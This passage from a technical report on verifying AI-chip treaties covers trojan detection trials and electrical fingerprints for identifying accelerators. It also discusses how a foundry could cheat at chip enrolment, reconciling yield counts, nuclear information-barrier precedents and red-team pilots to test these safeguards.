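The organisers could keep the cost down by using spare cells, which designers often leave in a chip for late corrections. Rewiring these cells requires new masks for only some of the wiring layers. The clean and modified chips would then have the same transistors and differ only in their connections. The organisers should also make some versions with entirely new cells, because reusing spare ones would not reproduce the leakage that added transistors would cause.

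A first trial could use large FPGAs. The same FPGA can run a design with and without a trojan, so researchers could measure the trojan's effect separately from differences between chips. They could then test whether the measuring team can still detect the trojan on units it has never seen. FPGA circuits are larger and slower than those in an accelerator, so success would justify the more expensive trial but not replace it.

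The accelerators should come from several wafers and production lots and include both new and heavily used units. The measuring team would set its alarm threshold before the organisers revealed which chips were modified. Otherwise it could choose a threshold that happened to separate the modified chips from the rest.

The most useful result would be the detection rate for trojans of different sizes, at a false-alarm rate that inspectors could tolerate. If the team caught all 60 chips with a given trojan, the organisers could be 95% confident that the team would miss fewer than 5% of such chips. They should repeat the measurements with power management on and off and with the memory active and idle, to find out how much each setting affects the result.

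The organisers should also give the team some batches in which every chip is clean and others in which every chip is modified. The team would analyse each batch first by itself and then against an outside reference, either a simulation or independently sourced chips. If it could recognise the wholly modified batches only with the reference, inspectors would know they needed one before relying on these measurements.

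## Whether electrical fingerprints can identify an accelerator in the field

The manufacturing differences that make trojans hard to detect could help inspectors recognise individual chips. If inspectors recorded the pattern of these differences in each accelerator at enrolment, they could later check whether the unit in the rack was the same one. A replica with a stolen key should fail this check because its silicon would be different. Researchers have told apart individual GPUs within small groups of the same model, including a group of 24 Nvidia H200s. But their experiments were short, and the GPUs' owners were not trying to fake the patterns.

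### Fingerprints from parts already in the chip

A fab cannot control exactly how process variation affects each transistor, which is why engineers call a circuit that measures the resulting differences a physically unclonable function (PUF). Even a state with the original masks could not deliberately make a second chip with the same pattern, though it might find a similar one by chance or imitate the original's responses in software.

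Some chips contain a purpose-built PUF, such as a set of loops around which signals run continuously, each at a slightly different speed. Inspectors cannot count on finding one in an existing accelerator, so they would have to use parts that are there for other reasons. There are four main candidates:

- **Start-up values.** Accelerators use static memory for caches and registers. Each cell contains two halves that compete when the power comes on, and the slightly stronger half usually wins, so the cell tends to start at the same value every time. Inspectors have to read it before any software overwrites it.
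- **Memory decay.** An accelerator's main memory is dynamic, which means that it stores bits as electric charge and has to refresh them constantly. If the refreshing pauses, the leakiest cells lose their bits first, and their positions form a pattern. *Memory-Centric Computing* (2026) lists other ways to provoke such errors, including reading the memory faster than its specifications allow.
- **Circuit delays.** If a chip's clock runs too fast or its voltage is too low, its slowest circuits start to give wrong answers. Which answers go wrong depends on the individual chip.
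- **Differences between cores.** A data-centre GPU has a hundred or more copies of the same processing unit. Software can compare their speeds, or see which of them wins a race.

An electrical fingerprint identifies only the part it comes from. The decay pattern comes from the memory stacks, so it would not reveal that someone had rebuilt the package with a different computing die.

### How close two readings have to be

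Two readings of the same chip are never quite identical, so inspectors need to measure how much they differ. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings of bits differ. It should be small between repeated readings of one chip and about half the number of bits between readings of two unrelated chips, because in that case each bit matches or differs by chance.

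*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) collects results from 37 studies of fingerprints that software can read on unmodified hardware. The table gives the ranges for some of them.

| Source | Two readings of one device | Readings of two devices |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up values of static memory | 0–10% of bits differ | 43–51% of bits differ |
| Timing errors in processors | 1–11% of bits differ | 31–51% of bits differ |
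| Timing errors in a GPU | 10% of bits differ | 56% of bits differ |
| Decay of dynamic memory | At least 35% of decayed cells in common | At most 4% of decayed cells in common |

Memory decay needs a different measure because most cells keep their bits. If 1,000 cells out of a million decay in each of two chips, and the chips have no decayed cells in common, they still disagree in only 2,000 positions, or 0.2%. Li and Merchant therefore prefer to divide the number of cells that decayed in both readings by the number that decayed in either. They also caution that results from different studies are only roughly comparable because the set-ups differed.

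Suppose a fingerprint has 256 independent bits and a noise level of 10%, which means that each bit has a 10% chance of changing between enrolment and a later reading. Inspectors accept the chip if no more than 64 bits differ. A genuine chip will differ from its record in about 26 bits on average, and an unrelated chip in 128. If C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 256, the chance of wrongly accepting an unrelated chip is:

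**Sum from k = 0 to 64 of C(256, k) × 0.5²⁵⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶**

The chance of wrongly rejecting the genuine chip is:

**Sum from k = 65 to 256 of C(256, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁵⁶⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹²**

Both errors are negligible, even for a large registry. A million chips form about 500 billion pairs, and the chance that at least one pair would match is about one in 8,000.

These figures depend heavily on the bits being independent. In a real chip, neighbouring transistors often vary together, and every chip of a model has the same layout, so knowing some bits may help predict others. If the 256 bits came in groups of four identical bits, for example, the fingerprint would contain only 64 independent bits.

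| | 256 independent bits | 64 independent bits, each repeated four times |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting an unrelated chip | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Chance of rejecting the genuine chip | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Entries in a registry of a million that one substitute would match, on average | Almost none | 39 |
| Genuine chips wrongly rejected when inspectors check a million | Almost none | About 140 |

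A cheating state could exploit the 39 matches by measuring a substitute chip, comparing its fingerprint with those of all its declared chips, and swapping it for one that matched. Inspectors could make this harder by using a longer fingerprint, but only if the extra bits were independent of the existing ones.

### Start-up memory in CPUs and GPUs

Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, searched ordinary computers for usable start-up values. They tried to read a CPU's registers earlier and earlier in its start-up by modifying first the operating system, then the program that loads it, and finally the firmware that runs before either. In the first attempt, they found scraps of text left by other software. By the last attempt, the registers contained only zeros. The CPU also appeared to clear its cache before anyone could read it.

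The researchers had more success with an older graphics card, the Nvidia GTX 295. They read about 490,000 bytes of start-up memory from each of 17 GPUs. Repeated readings of the same GPU differed in about 5% of bits, while readings of different GPUs differed in 40% to 60%. But a later version of Nvidia's driver cleared much of this memory, and they could not recover the start-up values on a newer Nvidia card.

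Manufacturers have good reason to clear memory, because doing so stops one program from reading data left by another. An accelerator could offer a command that reads the start-up values before the memory is cleared, but the manufacturer would have to add it. If the manufacturer answered to the inspected state, inspectors would have to worry that the command returned a stored number instead of the real values.

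### Telling apart GPUs of the same model

*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) identified GPUs through a web browser. The paper studied how websites might track people, so its method needed very little access to the hardware. The method gave some of a GPU's processing units a slow calculation and the others a quick one, then measured how long the GPU took to finish. It repeated this with different units to build a profile of the GPU.

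The software picked the right one of ten Nvidia GTX 1650s 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. For eight other groups of identical devices, its best results ranged from 37% to 93%. To check that the fingerprints came from the processors, Laor and colleagues swapped the processors of two computers, and the fingerprints moved with them.

Identification was much harder in a large experiment with volunteers' computers. After a single enrolment session for each device, the software's first choice was right about 5% of the time. That is roughly 100 times better than chance and may be enough to help a website track someone, but it is too inaccurate for inspectors to identify a chip.

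The experiment closest to a treaty inspection is by Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They rented 24 H200s from a cloud provider and had each GPU run races between its own processing units:

1. Inspectors send a seed, a number that determines the details of the races.
2. In each race, every processing unit waits for a time set by the seed, then reads a shared counter and raises it by one.
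3. The number that a unit reads shows when it reached the counter relative to the others.
4. The GPU runs many races and returns all the numbers as its fingerprint, which takes about 2.9 seconds.

Tee and Happel recorded ten fingerprints per GPU for each of two seeds. They used eight of the ten as the enrolment record and tried to match the other two to it. A single fingerprint identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two fingerprints raised this to 100%.

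In the test of 24 GPUs, the right GPU was always in the registry and the software chose the closest record, so it would also have found a match for a substitute it had never seen. To reject substitutes, inspectors would have to limit how far a reading could differ from the record. Tee and Happel found that readings of one GPU occasionally varied a lot, so a strict limit could reject genuine GPUs. Twenty-four GPUs also form only 276 pairs, a small sample for estimating how often two GPUs are too similar to distinguish. If even 1% of all pairs of H200s were that similar, a substitute would match about 10,000 entries in a registry of a million.

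In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) timed how long each of the 142 processing units in an L40, another data-centre GPU, took to fetch data from a shared cache. The times ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on the unit and where the data was. A second L40 had almost the same average but a noticeably different pattern, and software could always tell the two apart.

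Some of that difference may be easy to copy. The L40's die has 144 processing units, two of which are switched off in each GPU, and Alpay and Başaran think the choice of units probably contributes to the pattern. There are only 10,296 possible pairs, so a million L40s would include about 97 with each pair on average, and those would be hard to tell apart if the pair were the main difference. A fab could also switch off the same two units in a replica. Inspectors would need to show that the rest of the pattern, which no one sets deliberately, was distinctive enough by itself.

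Some other recent methods have not been shown to identify individual chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) distinguishes two Nvidia cards, but they are different products. The fingerprint in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) identifies a GPU's model, so it might detect a replacement of a different model but would miss one of the same model. None of these experiments included a Huawei accelerator.

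### Why overall speed is not enough

The simplest fingerprint would be a chip's speed. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) measured most of the GPUs in five large computing clusters and found that speeds typically varied by about 8% among GPUs of the same model in the same cluster. For example, two GPUs at the same temperature reached their 300-watt power limit at clock speeds of about 1,330 and 1,440 megahertz.

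On Summit, a US supercomputer with 27,648 Nvidia GPUs, a single GPU's speed typically varied by only 0.12% between repeated runs. Even if inspectors could distinguish any two speeds 0.12% apart, an 8% range of speeds would contain about 67 distinct values, and more than 400 GPUs on average would share each one. On a cluster of AMD GPUs, a single GPU's speed varied by about 6% between runs, nearly as much as the 7% spread between GPUs.

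Newer hardware varies in the same way. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20,000 working data-centre GPUs, from the V100 to the H200. Depending on the test, speeds differed by 1.6% to 14% between GPUs and by 1% to 6.5% between repeated runs on a typical GPU. Speed could support other evidence of identity, but firmware can slow a chip down, so a fast substitute could be made to match a slower original.

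### Heat, ageing, updates and repairs

In the earlier example with 256 independent bits, doubling the noise from 10% to 20% would cause inspectors to reject about 2% of genuine chips. Accepting up to 80 differing bits would reduce wrongful rejections to about seven in a million, and the chance of accepting an unrelated chip would still be only about one in a billion. But if the 256 bits were really 64 independent bits repeated four times, the same limit would let through about one unrelated chip in 500. A fingerprint therefore needs many independent bits to remain useful as the chip changes.

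Heat changes the speed of circuits and makes dynamic memory lose its charge sooner. Laor and colleagues saw no effect between 26 and 37°C, the only range they tested. Sinha and colleagues found GPU temperatures that differed by 30°C or more within a single air-cooled cluster. Voltage, which power management keeps adjusting, also affects speed. Inspectors could warm up each chip with the same program before a reading, or record fingerprints under several conditions at enrolment, as Tee and Happel suggest.

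A change in workload can make identification less accurate even when the underlying pattern is stable. Alpay and Başaran ran their L40 at full load for an hour, and the average time for each processing unit barely changed. But software trained to recognise individual processing units from readings of the idle GPU was right only 8.5% of the time under load. Retraining it on readings taken under load raised its accuracy to 91.4%.

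Ageing is harder to study quickly. Transistors gradually slow down with use, and the busiest ones may slow down most, so the pattern of speeds across a chip could change as well as the average. The longest laboratory test by Laor and colleagues covered 21 computers for only 24 days, whereas an accelerator may stay in service for several years. Even in that test, accuracy declined slightly in one of the two browsers. Inspectors could update an accelerator's recorded fingerprint at each visit to keep up with slow changes, but if they accepted a substitute by mistake, the update would replace the original fingerprint with the substitute's.

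Restarts and software updates can suddenly make fingerprinting less accurate. When Laor and colleagues restarted a group of computers, accuracy fell to about 50%. Some devices kept the same fingerprint, while others produced a new one after every restart. A browser update reduced accuracy from about 90% to 60%. Inspectors should therefore use a fixed version of the measuring software. If the accelerator's firmware had to change, they could take a reading, watch the update and immediately take another.

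A cheating state could also blame a repair when a chip fails to match its recorded fingerprint. Inspectors would need separate records for the computing die and the memory, so that replacing the memory would not hide a change of die. They could also require the state to report each repair in advance and keep the broken parts for inspection.

### Taking a reading without trusting the host

In normal use, a server's CPU sends programs to the accelerator and passes on its answers. If the inspected state controls that server, it can change the answers on the way. Inspectors could avoid this by testing the accelerator in a server of their own:

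1. They choose a chip, keep it in sight, and watch the operator's technicians remove it.
2. The operator erases the chip's memory, so that the inspectors cannot copy an AI model from it.
3. The inspectors connect the chip to their own server, power supply and cooling system, with no link to any network.
4. They bring it to a set temperature, run the fingerprinting program and compare the result with the chip's record.

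The inspected state would probably want to examine the test server first, in case it was built to steal secrets or damage chips. Removing accelerators also takes time, so inspectors might remove only a random sample.

This removes the host from the measurement, but the accelerator still runs the test and reports the result. A substitute with access to the expected answers can return them even if its silicon lacks the right pattern. Van Aubel and colleagues similarly noted that an attacker who can read the fingerprint in a machine's start-up memory can use it to impersonate the machine.

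This kind of fraud, called replay, is easiest if each chip has only one recorded fingerprint. Tee and Happel therefore use a new seed for every check. If inspectors used two seeds per visit and visited four times a year for five years, they would need 40 seeds. Recording eight fingerprints for each seed would take about 15 minutes per chip. The inspectors would have to keep each seed secret until they used it, even from the state that owned the chip.

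The state would struggle to prepare answers to every possible seed. Running all of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds at 2.9 seconds each would take nearly 400 years. Using more chips would not speed this up, because only the genuine chip can produce its answers.

A better strategy would be to record the genuine chip's answers to several thousand seeds and train software to predict the rest. The predictions would not have to be perfect, since inspectors must allow for noise. Tee and Happel acknowledge that their method is secure only if nobody can simulate a chip accurately and quickly enough, and they recommend repeated attempts to break it.

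In a remote check, a substitute could also forward the seed to the genuine chip at another site and pass on the reply. Tee and Happel want inspectors to notice the delay, but the state might speed up the calculation to offset it. Saving 1% of the 2.9 seconds would give signals travelling at the speed of light enough time to reach a genuine chip more than 4,000 kilometres away and return. A test on a disconnected server prevents this.

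Inspectors could make replay even harder by taking measurements with their own instruments, such as electromagnetic emissions above one processing unit at a time. The substitute would then have to produce the right physical signal in the right place as well as the right numbers. But in all of the experiments above, the GPU or its host reported the measurements, so the experiments do not show whether an external probe could tell one accelerator from another.

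*CPU-Auth* (2026) describes hardware fingerprints as cheaper than a dedicated security component but inherently less secure. A treaty could use them alongside signed attestation, so that a state faking a chip would have to both copy its key and imitate its electrical fingerprint.

### Optical marks and surface texture

Harack and colleagues suggest gluing glitter to an accelerator. Inspectors can then photograph the glitter under lights from several directions, without querying the chip. The flakes lie at different angles, so they shine differently in each photograph, and a flat printed copy would not reproduce these changes.

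Inspectors could also photograph the fine scratches and roughness of the package. This adds nothing to the package, which might reassure an owner worried about heat or hidden devices. But ordinary handling could change the surface, and some packages may be too smooth to give a reliable pattern.

| | Electrical fingerprint read through the chip | Added optical mark | Natural surface texture |
|---|---|---|---|
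| What it identifies | The die or memory it comes from | The mark and the parts it is attached to | The outer surface |
| Who controls the measurement | Partly the chip | The inspector | The inspector |
| How a substitute might pass | By returning stored or predicted answers | By carrying a mark moved from the genuine unit | By carrying the genuine unit's lid |
| Likely causes of false alarms | Heat, ageing and new software | Damage during maintenance | Scratches, cleaning and thermal paste |

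The main weakness of both optical methods is that they identify the surface of the chip's package rather than the circuit inside, so a state could move the lid from a genuine accelerator to a decoy. To prevent this, inspectors could place the mark across the joint between the lid and the package, using an adhesive that breaks up if anyone separates them. A second mark could span the joint between the package and the circuit board.

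Inspectors would have to put the mark on an exposed edge or remove the heat sink for each reading. The mark would also have to survive years of heating and cooling, and routine maintenance could damage it.

Optical and electrical checks complement each other. An electrical check would expose a decoy in a genuine casing, which might pass the optical check, unless the decoy could replay the genuine chip's responses. A working replica that simulates the genuine chip well might pass the electrical check, but it would fail the optical one because it lacks the right mark.

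Even a match on both counts shows only that the unit is the one first recorded, not that its design can be trusted. The match is also useful only if someone trustworthy made that recording. A fingerprint could also miss a later change to the circuit. If someone used a focused ion beam to cut one wire in an operation counter, the races between processing units would probably have the same results as before.

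### Following thousands of accelerators for years

Researchers would have to measure thousands of accelerators repeatedly throughout their working lives to find out whether fingerprints would work in a treaty. A trial might measure 5,000 units of one model, from several production lots, every three months for five years. It should then cover a second model from a different manufacturer, because a method that works on Nvidia's chips may fail on Huawei's.

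A trial needs to test many chips because a large registry gives a substitute many chances to match an entry by mistake. Five thousand chips form about 12.5 million pairs. If no pair matched by mistake, researchers could be 95% confident that the false-match rate was below about one in four million, provided that the pairs behaved like independent tests. At that rate, a substitute would match at most 0.24 entries on average in a registry of a million. If a trial tested only 100 chips and found no false matches, the rate could still be as high as about one in 1,650, which would allow some 600 matches in the same registry.

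False rejections are harder to rule out. Even if all 5,000 genuine chips tested remained recognisable for five years, up to 0.06% of such chips, or 600 in a million, might still become unrecognisable. Inspectors would therefore need another way to identify a chip that failed the fingerprint check, such as an intact optical mark.

The trial should include events likely to alter a reading. Researchers would measure some chips before and after shipping or restarting them, updating their firmware, or replacing their cooling equipment. They would record each chip's temperature, voltage and hours of use. They would also leave several hundred chips out of the registry to measure how often the method wrongly accepted an unregistered chip. They should choose the acceptance threshold from the first year's readings and then keep it fixed.

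A separate team would try to defeat the method. It would have genuine chips, the source code of the fingerprinting program and thousands of recorded answers. It would build software to predict the answers it had not seen. To defeat the optical marks, it would try to move lids and labels from one unit to another.

A large data-centre operator could host the trial without taking many chips out of service. Golden and colleagues refer to one fleet of 286,212 H100s, and a reading like Tee and Happel's takes a few seconds. The operator might also benefit, since Sinha and colleagues found that regular measurements can identify failing GPUs early.

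## Who can be trusted to record chip identities at the foundry

If an accelerator is made in the inspected state, the first people able to record its key or fingerprint work for the foundry or for the company that packages and tests its dies. Both companies may answer to that state. If those employees enrol a substitute as genuine, it will pass every later identity check.

### How a signing key enters the registry

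Manufacturers install a chip's key at a test station, before or after packaging. A careful version of the process goes like this:

1. The chip draws a secret from its own random-number generator and writes it into fuses that nobody can reset. In a weaker version, a factory computer invents the secret and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip derives its private key from the secret, works out the matching public key, and sends out only the public key. It signs the message to prove that it holds the private key.
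3. The test station adds the serial number and passes the request to a certificate authority, an organisation whose signature others have agreed to trust.
4. The authority signs a certificate, a statement that this public key belongs to the chip with this serial number.
5. The manufacturer stores the certificate on the chip or in a database, and the treaty's inspectors copy the public key into their registry.

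If everyone follows these steps, nobody sees the chip's secret. The Internet Research Task Force contrasts this with a SIM card, whose secret the phone company also holds. Under a treaty, a shared secret would let whoever kept the registry impersonate any chip, so a state could dismiss an incriminating message from a chip as the inspectors' forgery.

According to Nvidia, each Blackwell GPU has a private signing key that is fused in at manufacture and never exposed to software, firmware or the host server. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the scheme for the previous generation, Hopper, in which an Nvidia provisioning authority signs the GPU's certificate. A customer checks a chain of five certificates and confirms that Nvidia has not revoked them. For a security chip in its network switches, Nvidia documents a root authority, an intermediate authority at its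 headquarters, and provisioning authorities for its manufacturing facilities, which certify the individual devices. Nvidia publishes certificates through a public web service.

Nvidia advertises attestation as cryptographic proof that a GPU is genuine. That is a reasonable description for a customer who trusts Nvidia, which holds the root key, certifies the chips and keeps the database. If Huawei used the same arrangement, a Chinese company would control all three. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* identifies GPUs from their timing to avoid relying on the vendor's keys, but someone honest still has to record the timing first.

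Some open designs require less trust in the factory. The provisioning documents for the OpenTitan root of trust in Open Se Cura, an open-source project from Google, assume that neither the foundry nor the assembly-and-test company can be trusted to keep device secrets or certificate-signing keys confidential. Caliptra is another open-source root of trust, intended for data-centre chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* explains that the manufacturer has to install the fuse settings and an identity certificate, but it does not cover how to secure the provisioning infrastructure to certification standards. A treaty would have to specify how to do this, and also assume that the chip's designer might be dishonest.

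### How a fingerprint enters the registry

A fingerprint does not require a secret inside the chip. Inspectors could run Tee and Happel's program on the same kind of test server they would use for later readings, and store the results with the chip's serial number. At 15 minutes per chip, which is enough for 40 seeds, enrolling 100,000 accelerators would take 25,000 hours, or about 52 days with twenty stations running day and night.

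Inspectors can publish a list of public keys, but they must keep the unused seeds secret. On the day they make each record, they could give the state a hash of it. Harack and colleagues call this a cryptographic commitment, because anyone can later confirm that the record has not changed, even if they had not seen it before.

The state made the chip, and the chip receives the seeds during enrolment. Forty 32-bit seeds take up only 160 bytes, so a modified chip could save them in hidden storage. The state could later retrieve them, run them again on the same chip, and load the answers into a substitute. Inspectors could compare the contents of any separate firmware memory before and after enrolment, but they would have to examine the chip's design to rule out storage on the die.

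### Four ways to cheat at enrolment

| What the foundry does | What the state gains | Later check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrols a replica or modified chip as genuine | A substitute whose key and fingerprint match the registry | Examination of the chip itself, such as imaging a random sample |
| Keeps a copy of a private key | Another chip that can sign as the declared one | A fingerprint or optical mark, if the other chip takes the declared one's place |
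| Gives two chips one identity | A spare chip with a valid serial number and certificate | A fingerprint check on the spare, or finding both chips at once |
| Leaves a chip out of the registry | An accelerator that inspectors never ask to see | Production counts, or someone finding the chip |

Checking signatures would not expose any of these methods, because the signatures would all be valid or nobody would ask for one. Leaving chips out of the record is the simplest method, because it requires no forged hardware or stolen keys, and the chips can be genuine.

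### Watching the test line and sharing the signature

Inspectors could stand at final test, where finished packages are checked before shipping. They would check that each chip that passed received one registry entry, and they could pick chips for laboratory examination without advance notice. Keeping one inspector at a post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays, so posts at wafer testing, final test and the scrap area would need about 15 people if all three were at one site. But inspectors at one test line cannot see chips that go to another, and a different company often does the packaging.

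The treaty could also require both the state's authority and the inspectors to sign each certificate. This would stop the foundry from adding entries after the inspectors had left, but not from putting a modified chip in the test socket while they watched.

Generating keys on the chip prevents factory staff from copying them, provided that the chip's random-number generator has not been rigged. A dishonest designer could make the generator derive its output from the chip's serial number using a secret formula. The output would pass every statistical test for randomness, but a state that knew the formula could calculate each private key without touching the chip. Adding a random number from the inspectors might not help, because a rigged chip could leak the finished key through small variations in its later signatures. Inspectors would have to check the design of the key-generating circuit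 and confirm that the manufactured chips match it.

Baker and colleagues list secure key generation among the problems inspectors face if they distrust the chip's designer and manufacturer. They note that cryptographic systems commonly allow keys to be revoked, so a stolen key need not be a permanent weakness. Inspectors who suspected a leak could revoke the old key and enrol a new one, but if the key generator were rigged, the new key would be as predictable as the old one.

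Copied keys are less of a threat if inspectors also record each chip's fingerprint with their own equipment, because a replica with a copied key should still fail the fingerprint check.

### Enrolling again at the data centre

Inspectors would enrol each chip again on arrival and compare the new fingerprint with the factory's, which would reveal whether someone had swapped the chip in transit. They would add an optical mark once the chip was in place. Harack and colleagues similarly suggest that inspectors watch the installation of chips whose keys they will later rely on.

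Existing security designs allow a chip to have a second identity. The OpenTitan documents distinguish a Creator Identity, which the manufacturer installs, from an Owner Identity, which the chip's owner can certify at the factory or after a change of ownership. A treaty could add an identity that both the state and the inspectors certify. Its key should not come from the same secret as the manufacturer's key, or copying that secret would compromise both.

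For chips made before the treaty, enrolment at the data centre may be the only option. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two starting points for tracking chips: monitoring the fabs, or having states report their existing chips and sending inspectors to check. Baker and colleagues expect existing chips to be a challenge, but think inspectors could perhaps verify the locations and owners of many of them retroactively. Neither approach shows that an old chip was unmodified when it left the fab.

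A second enrolment also misses any chip that never arrives. To find those, inspectors have to go back to the factory's production records.

### How many chips an uncertain yield can hide

Inspectors could compare the number of wafers entering the fab with the number of finished accelerators in the registry. This is difficult because many dies fail, and an honest manufacturer may not know in advance how many.

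Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a year, each with room for 60 large dies, and each accelerator uses two dies. The state reports that 50% of dies work and that 80% of packages work after assembly.

1. The wafers have room for 600,000 dies, of which 300,000 reportedly work.
2. These are enough for 150,000 packages, of which 120,000 reportedly pass final test. The registry contains 120,000 entries.
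3. From their knowledge of similar factories, the inspectors think the die yield could be up to 52% and the packaging yield up to 81%.
4. At those rates, the fab would have made 312,000 good dies and 126,360 accelerators.

As many as 6,360 accelerators, or 5.3% of the declared output, could therefore be missing without contradicting anything the inspectors know. The state could take as many again the next year. A cheating state would understate both yields, so the two errors would not partly cancel out as random errors would.

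Falsely reporting wafers as broken could hide more accelerators. By the state's figures, each wafer yields about 12 finished accelerators, so falsely reporting 1% of the wafers as broken would hide another 1,200.

Inspectors can shrink the gap by keeping the rejected parts under seal. They would have to account for 300,000 rejected dies and 30,000 rejected packages.

| What inspectors do | Accelerators that could still be missing |
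|---|---|
| Count wafers in and accelerators out | 6,360 |
| Also seal all rejects, and find that 3,000 random dies and 3,000 random packages are all faulty | About 150 |
| Also watch the destruction of every reject, and lose track of one in 10,000 | About 15 |

The figure of 150 is the upper limit at 95% confidence for each sample. It is valid only if rejects are useless, but a die that narrowly misses its speed target might work well in a secret data centre. A foundry could also make good dies fail the test temporarily. Watching the rejects being crushed avoids having to decide which are really faulty.

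Counts from other companies provide a separate check. The hidden accelerators in the first row would require 6,000 extra packages, each with an interposer to join the dies to memory. If inspectors could account for interposers to within 0.5%, the state could hide only about 750 of them. This check works best if the interposer supplier does not answer to the same government.

Many manufacturers also program each die with its production lot, wafer number and position on the wafer. Inspectors could require the registry to include these details. A foundry could still invent them, but it could not claim that two genuine dies came from the same place on the same wafer.

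To check the wafer count itself, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests installing instruments on chipmaking machines or their power systems, tracking purchases of materials, and permanently monitoring what leaves the fab. Harack and colleagues credit the success of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty partly to equipment that let the United States check missiles leaving a Soviet facility. That equipment took years to develop before the treaty was signed. Dies are much harder to detect at an exit than missiles because they are small enough to fit in a pocket.

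Manufacturers treat yields as trade secrets, so an honest state might object to these counts. The two sides could build a simple device that takes the confidential figures and reports only whether the totals agree within a set margin, though both would have to trust the device.

### Choosing which units to use and which to dismantle

The same problem affects test stations and the modules that hold certificate-signing keys. The state may suspect espionage if the inspectors supply this equipment, while the inspectors may suspect that state-supplied equipment enrols false chips.

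Random selection could help both sides. The maker delivers several units that should be identical. The inspectors then choose at random which to use and which to dismantle, and the maker has no chance to alter the chosen ones afterwards. If the maker supplies N units and inspectors use u of them, the chance that a single bad unit ends up in use is:

**u / N**

| Units supplied | Units used | Units dismantled | Chance that a single bad unit escapes |
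|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99,700 | 300 | 99.7% |

These figures assume that dismantling a bad unit always exposes it. Supplying more bad units raises a cheat's risk of exposure. If two of ten units are bad and inspectors use one and dismantle the other nine, they are certain to dismantle at least one bad unit. A maker who hides one bad unit among ten every year for three years has a 0.1% chance of never being exposed.

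As the last row shows, this is a poor way to find one bad accelerator, because the state wants to keep nearly all of them. It suits enrolment equipment because a few stations can process many chips and the parties can afford to destroy spares. It fails if the maker alters every unit in a way that dismantling cannot reveal, so the equipment has to be simple enough to examine thoroughly.

### What nuclear inspectors built

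Nuclear researchers have worked on equipment that two parties can trust even if they distrust each other. To verify that a warhead is being dismantled, inspectors want to confirm that a container holds weapon material, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is a closed device that takes the measurement and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device, because it could leak the design to the inspectors or be rigged to show a green light.

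The UK and Norway jointly developed such a device under the UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state and the UK playing the inspectors. Cobalt-60, a radioactive material, stood in for the contents of a warhead, and the device checked for its characteristic gamma rays. The designers kept the device simple and inexpensive so that the parties could make several copies and choose among them at random. The exercise tested the procedures and a working prototype, but not against a government that had spent years preparing to defeat them.

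*Information Barrier Experimental* (Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser, 2018) describes a prototype for warhead inspections built on an open-source computing platform, so that anyone could inspect its software and much of its design. Open plans do not show what is inside a particular chip. To address this, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes another prototype built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The 6502 has only about 3,500 transistors, and its features are hundreds of times larger than those of modern chips. Nobody was planning to use it for warhead inspections when it was designed, so its designers had no reason to add a backdoor for them. Kütt and Glaser demonstrated the system with radioactive sources rather than real warheads.

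A similar approach might work for parts of an enrolment station. Counting chips, hashing records and signing certificates do not require a fast processor, because each AI chip passes through the station only once or twice. The two sides could use old or very simple processors for these tasks, buy them from unrelated sources, and dismantle a random selection.

The accelerator being enrolled is much harder to trust than the recording equipment. It has roughly ten million times as many transistors as the 6502, a processor from 1975, and the state would not accept such a simple chip in its place. The accelerator might also detect the enrolment program and operate normally until the program ends, whereas a warhead cannot change its radiation when measured. Nuclear experience therefore helps more with the recording equipment than with deciding whether the chip is genuine and unmodified.

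### A pilot with deliberate false enrolments

A joint enrolment pilot at a working fab would show how well these safeguards catch a dishonest foundry. Inspectors would enrol perhaps 20,000 chips over a year while a red team inside the factory tried to register false ones. The pilot could sensibly start at a fab using an older process, whose trade secrets are less valuable. It should then move to an accelerator's packaging line, where large dies and memory complicate the accounting.

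The red team would try each kind of cheating about 50 times. It would copy keys into other chips, give two chips the same identity, slip in units with a known modification, and take finished chips away before enrolment. If inspectors caught all 50 attempts of one kind, they could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 6% of similar attempts. The organisers should record which safeguard caught each attempt, because an expensive safeguard that never caught anything might not be worth keeping.

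The red team would also disguise good dies as rejects and remove them, taking 10 in one month, 100 in another and 1,000 in a third, to find the smallest loss that inspectors noticed. In some months it would remove nothing, to measure how often the factory's totals fail to agree even when no dies have been taken. Treaty drafters need to know this before they decide what discrepancy justifies an accusation.

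A state might also try to recruit an inspector, so one member of each inspection shift should secretly work for the red team. If that person could register a false chip alone, the treaty would need to require a second inspector to approve every entry.

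## Whether substitution is likelier than hiding undeclared compute

Checks on declared chips achieve little if a state can do forbidden work on undeclared ones. Inspectors have a limited budget, so they need some sense of which kind of cheating is more likely.

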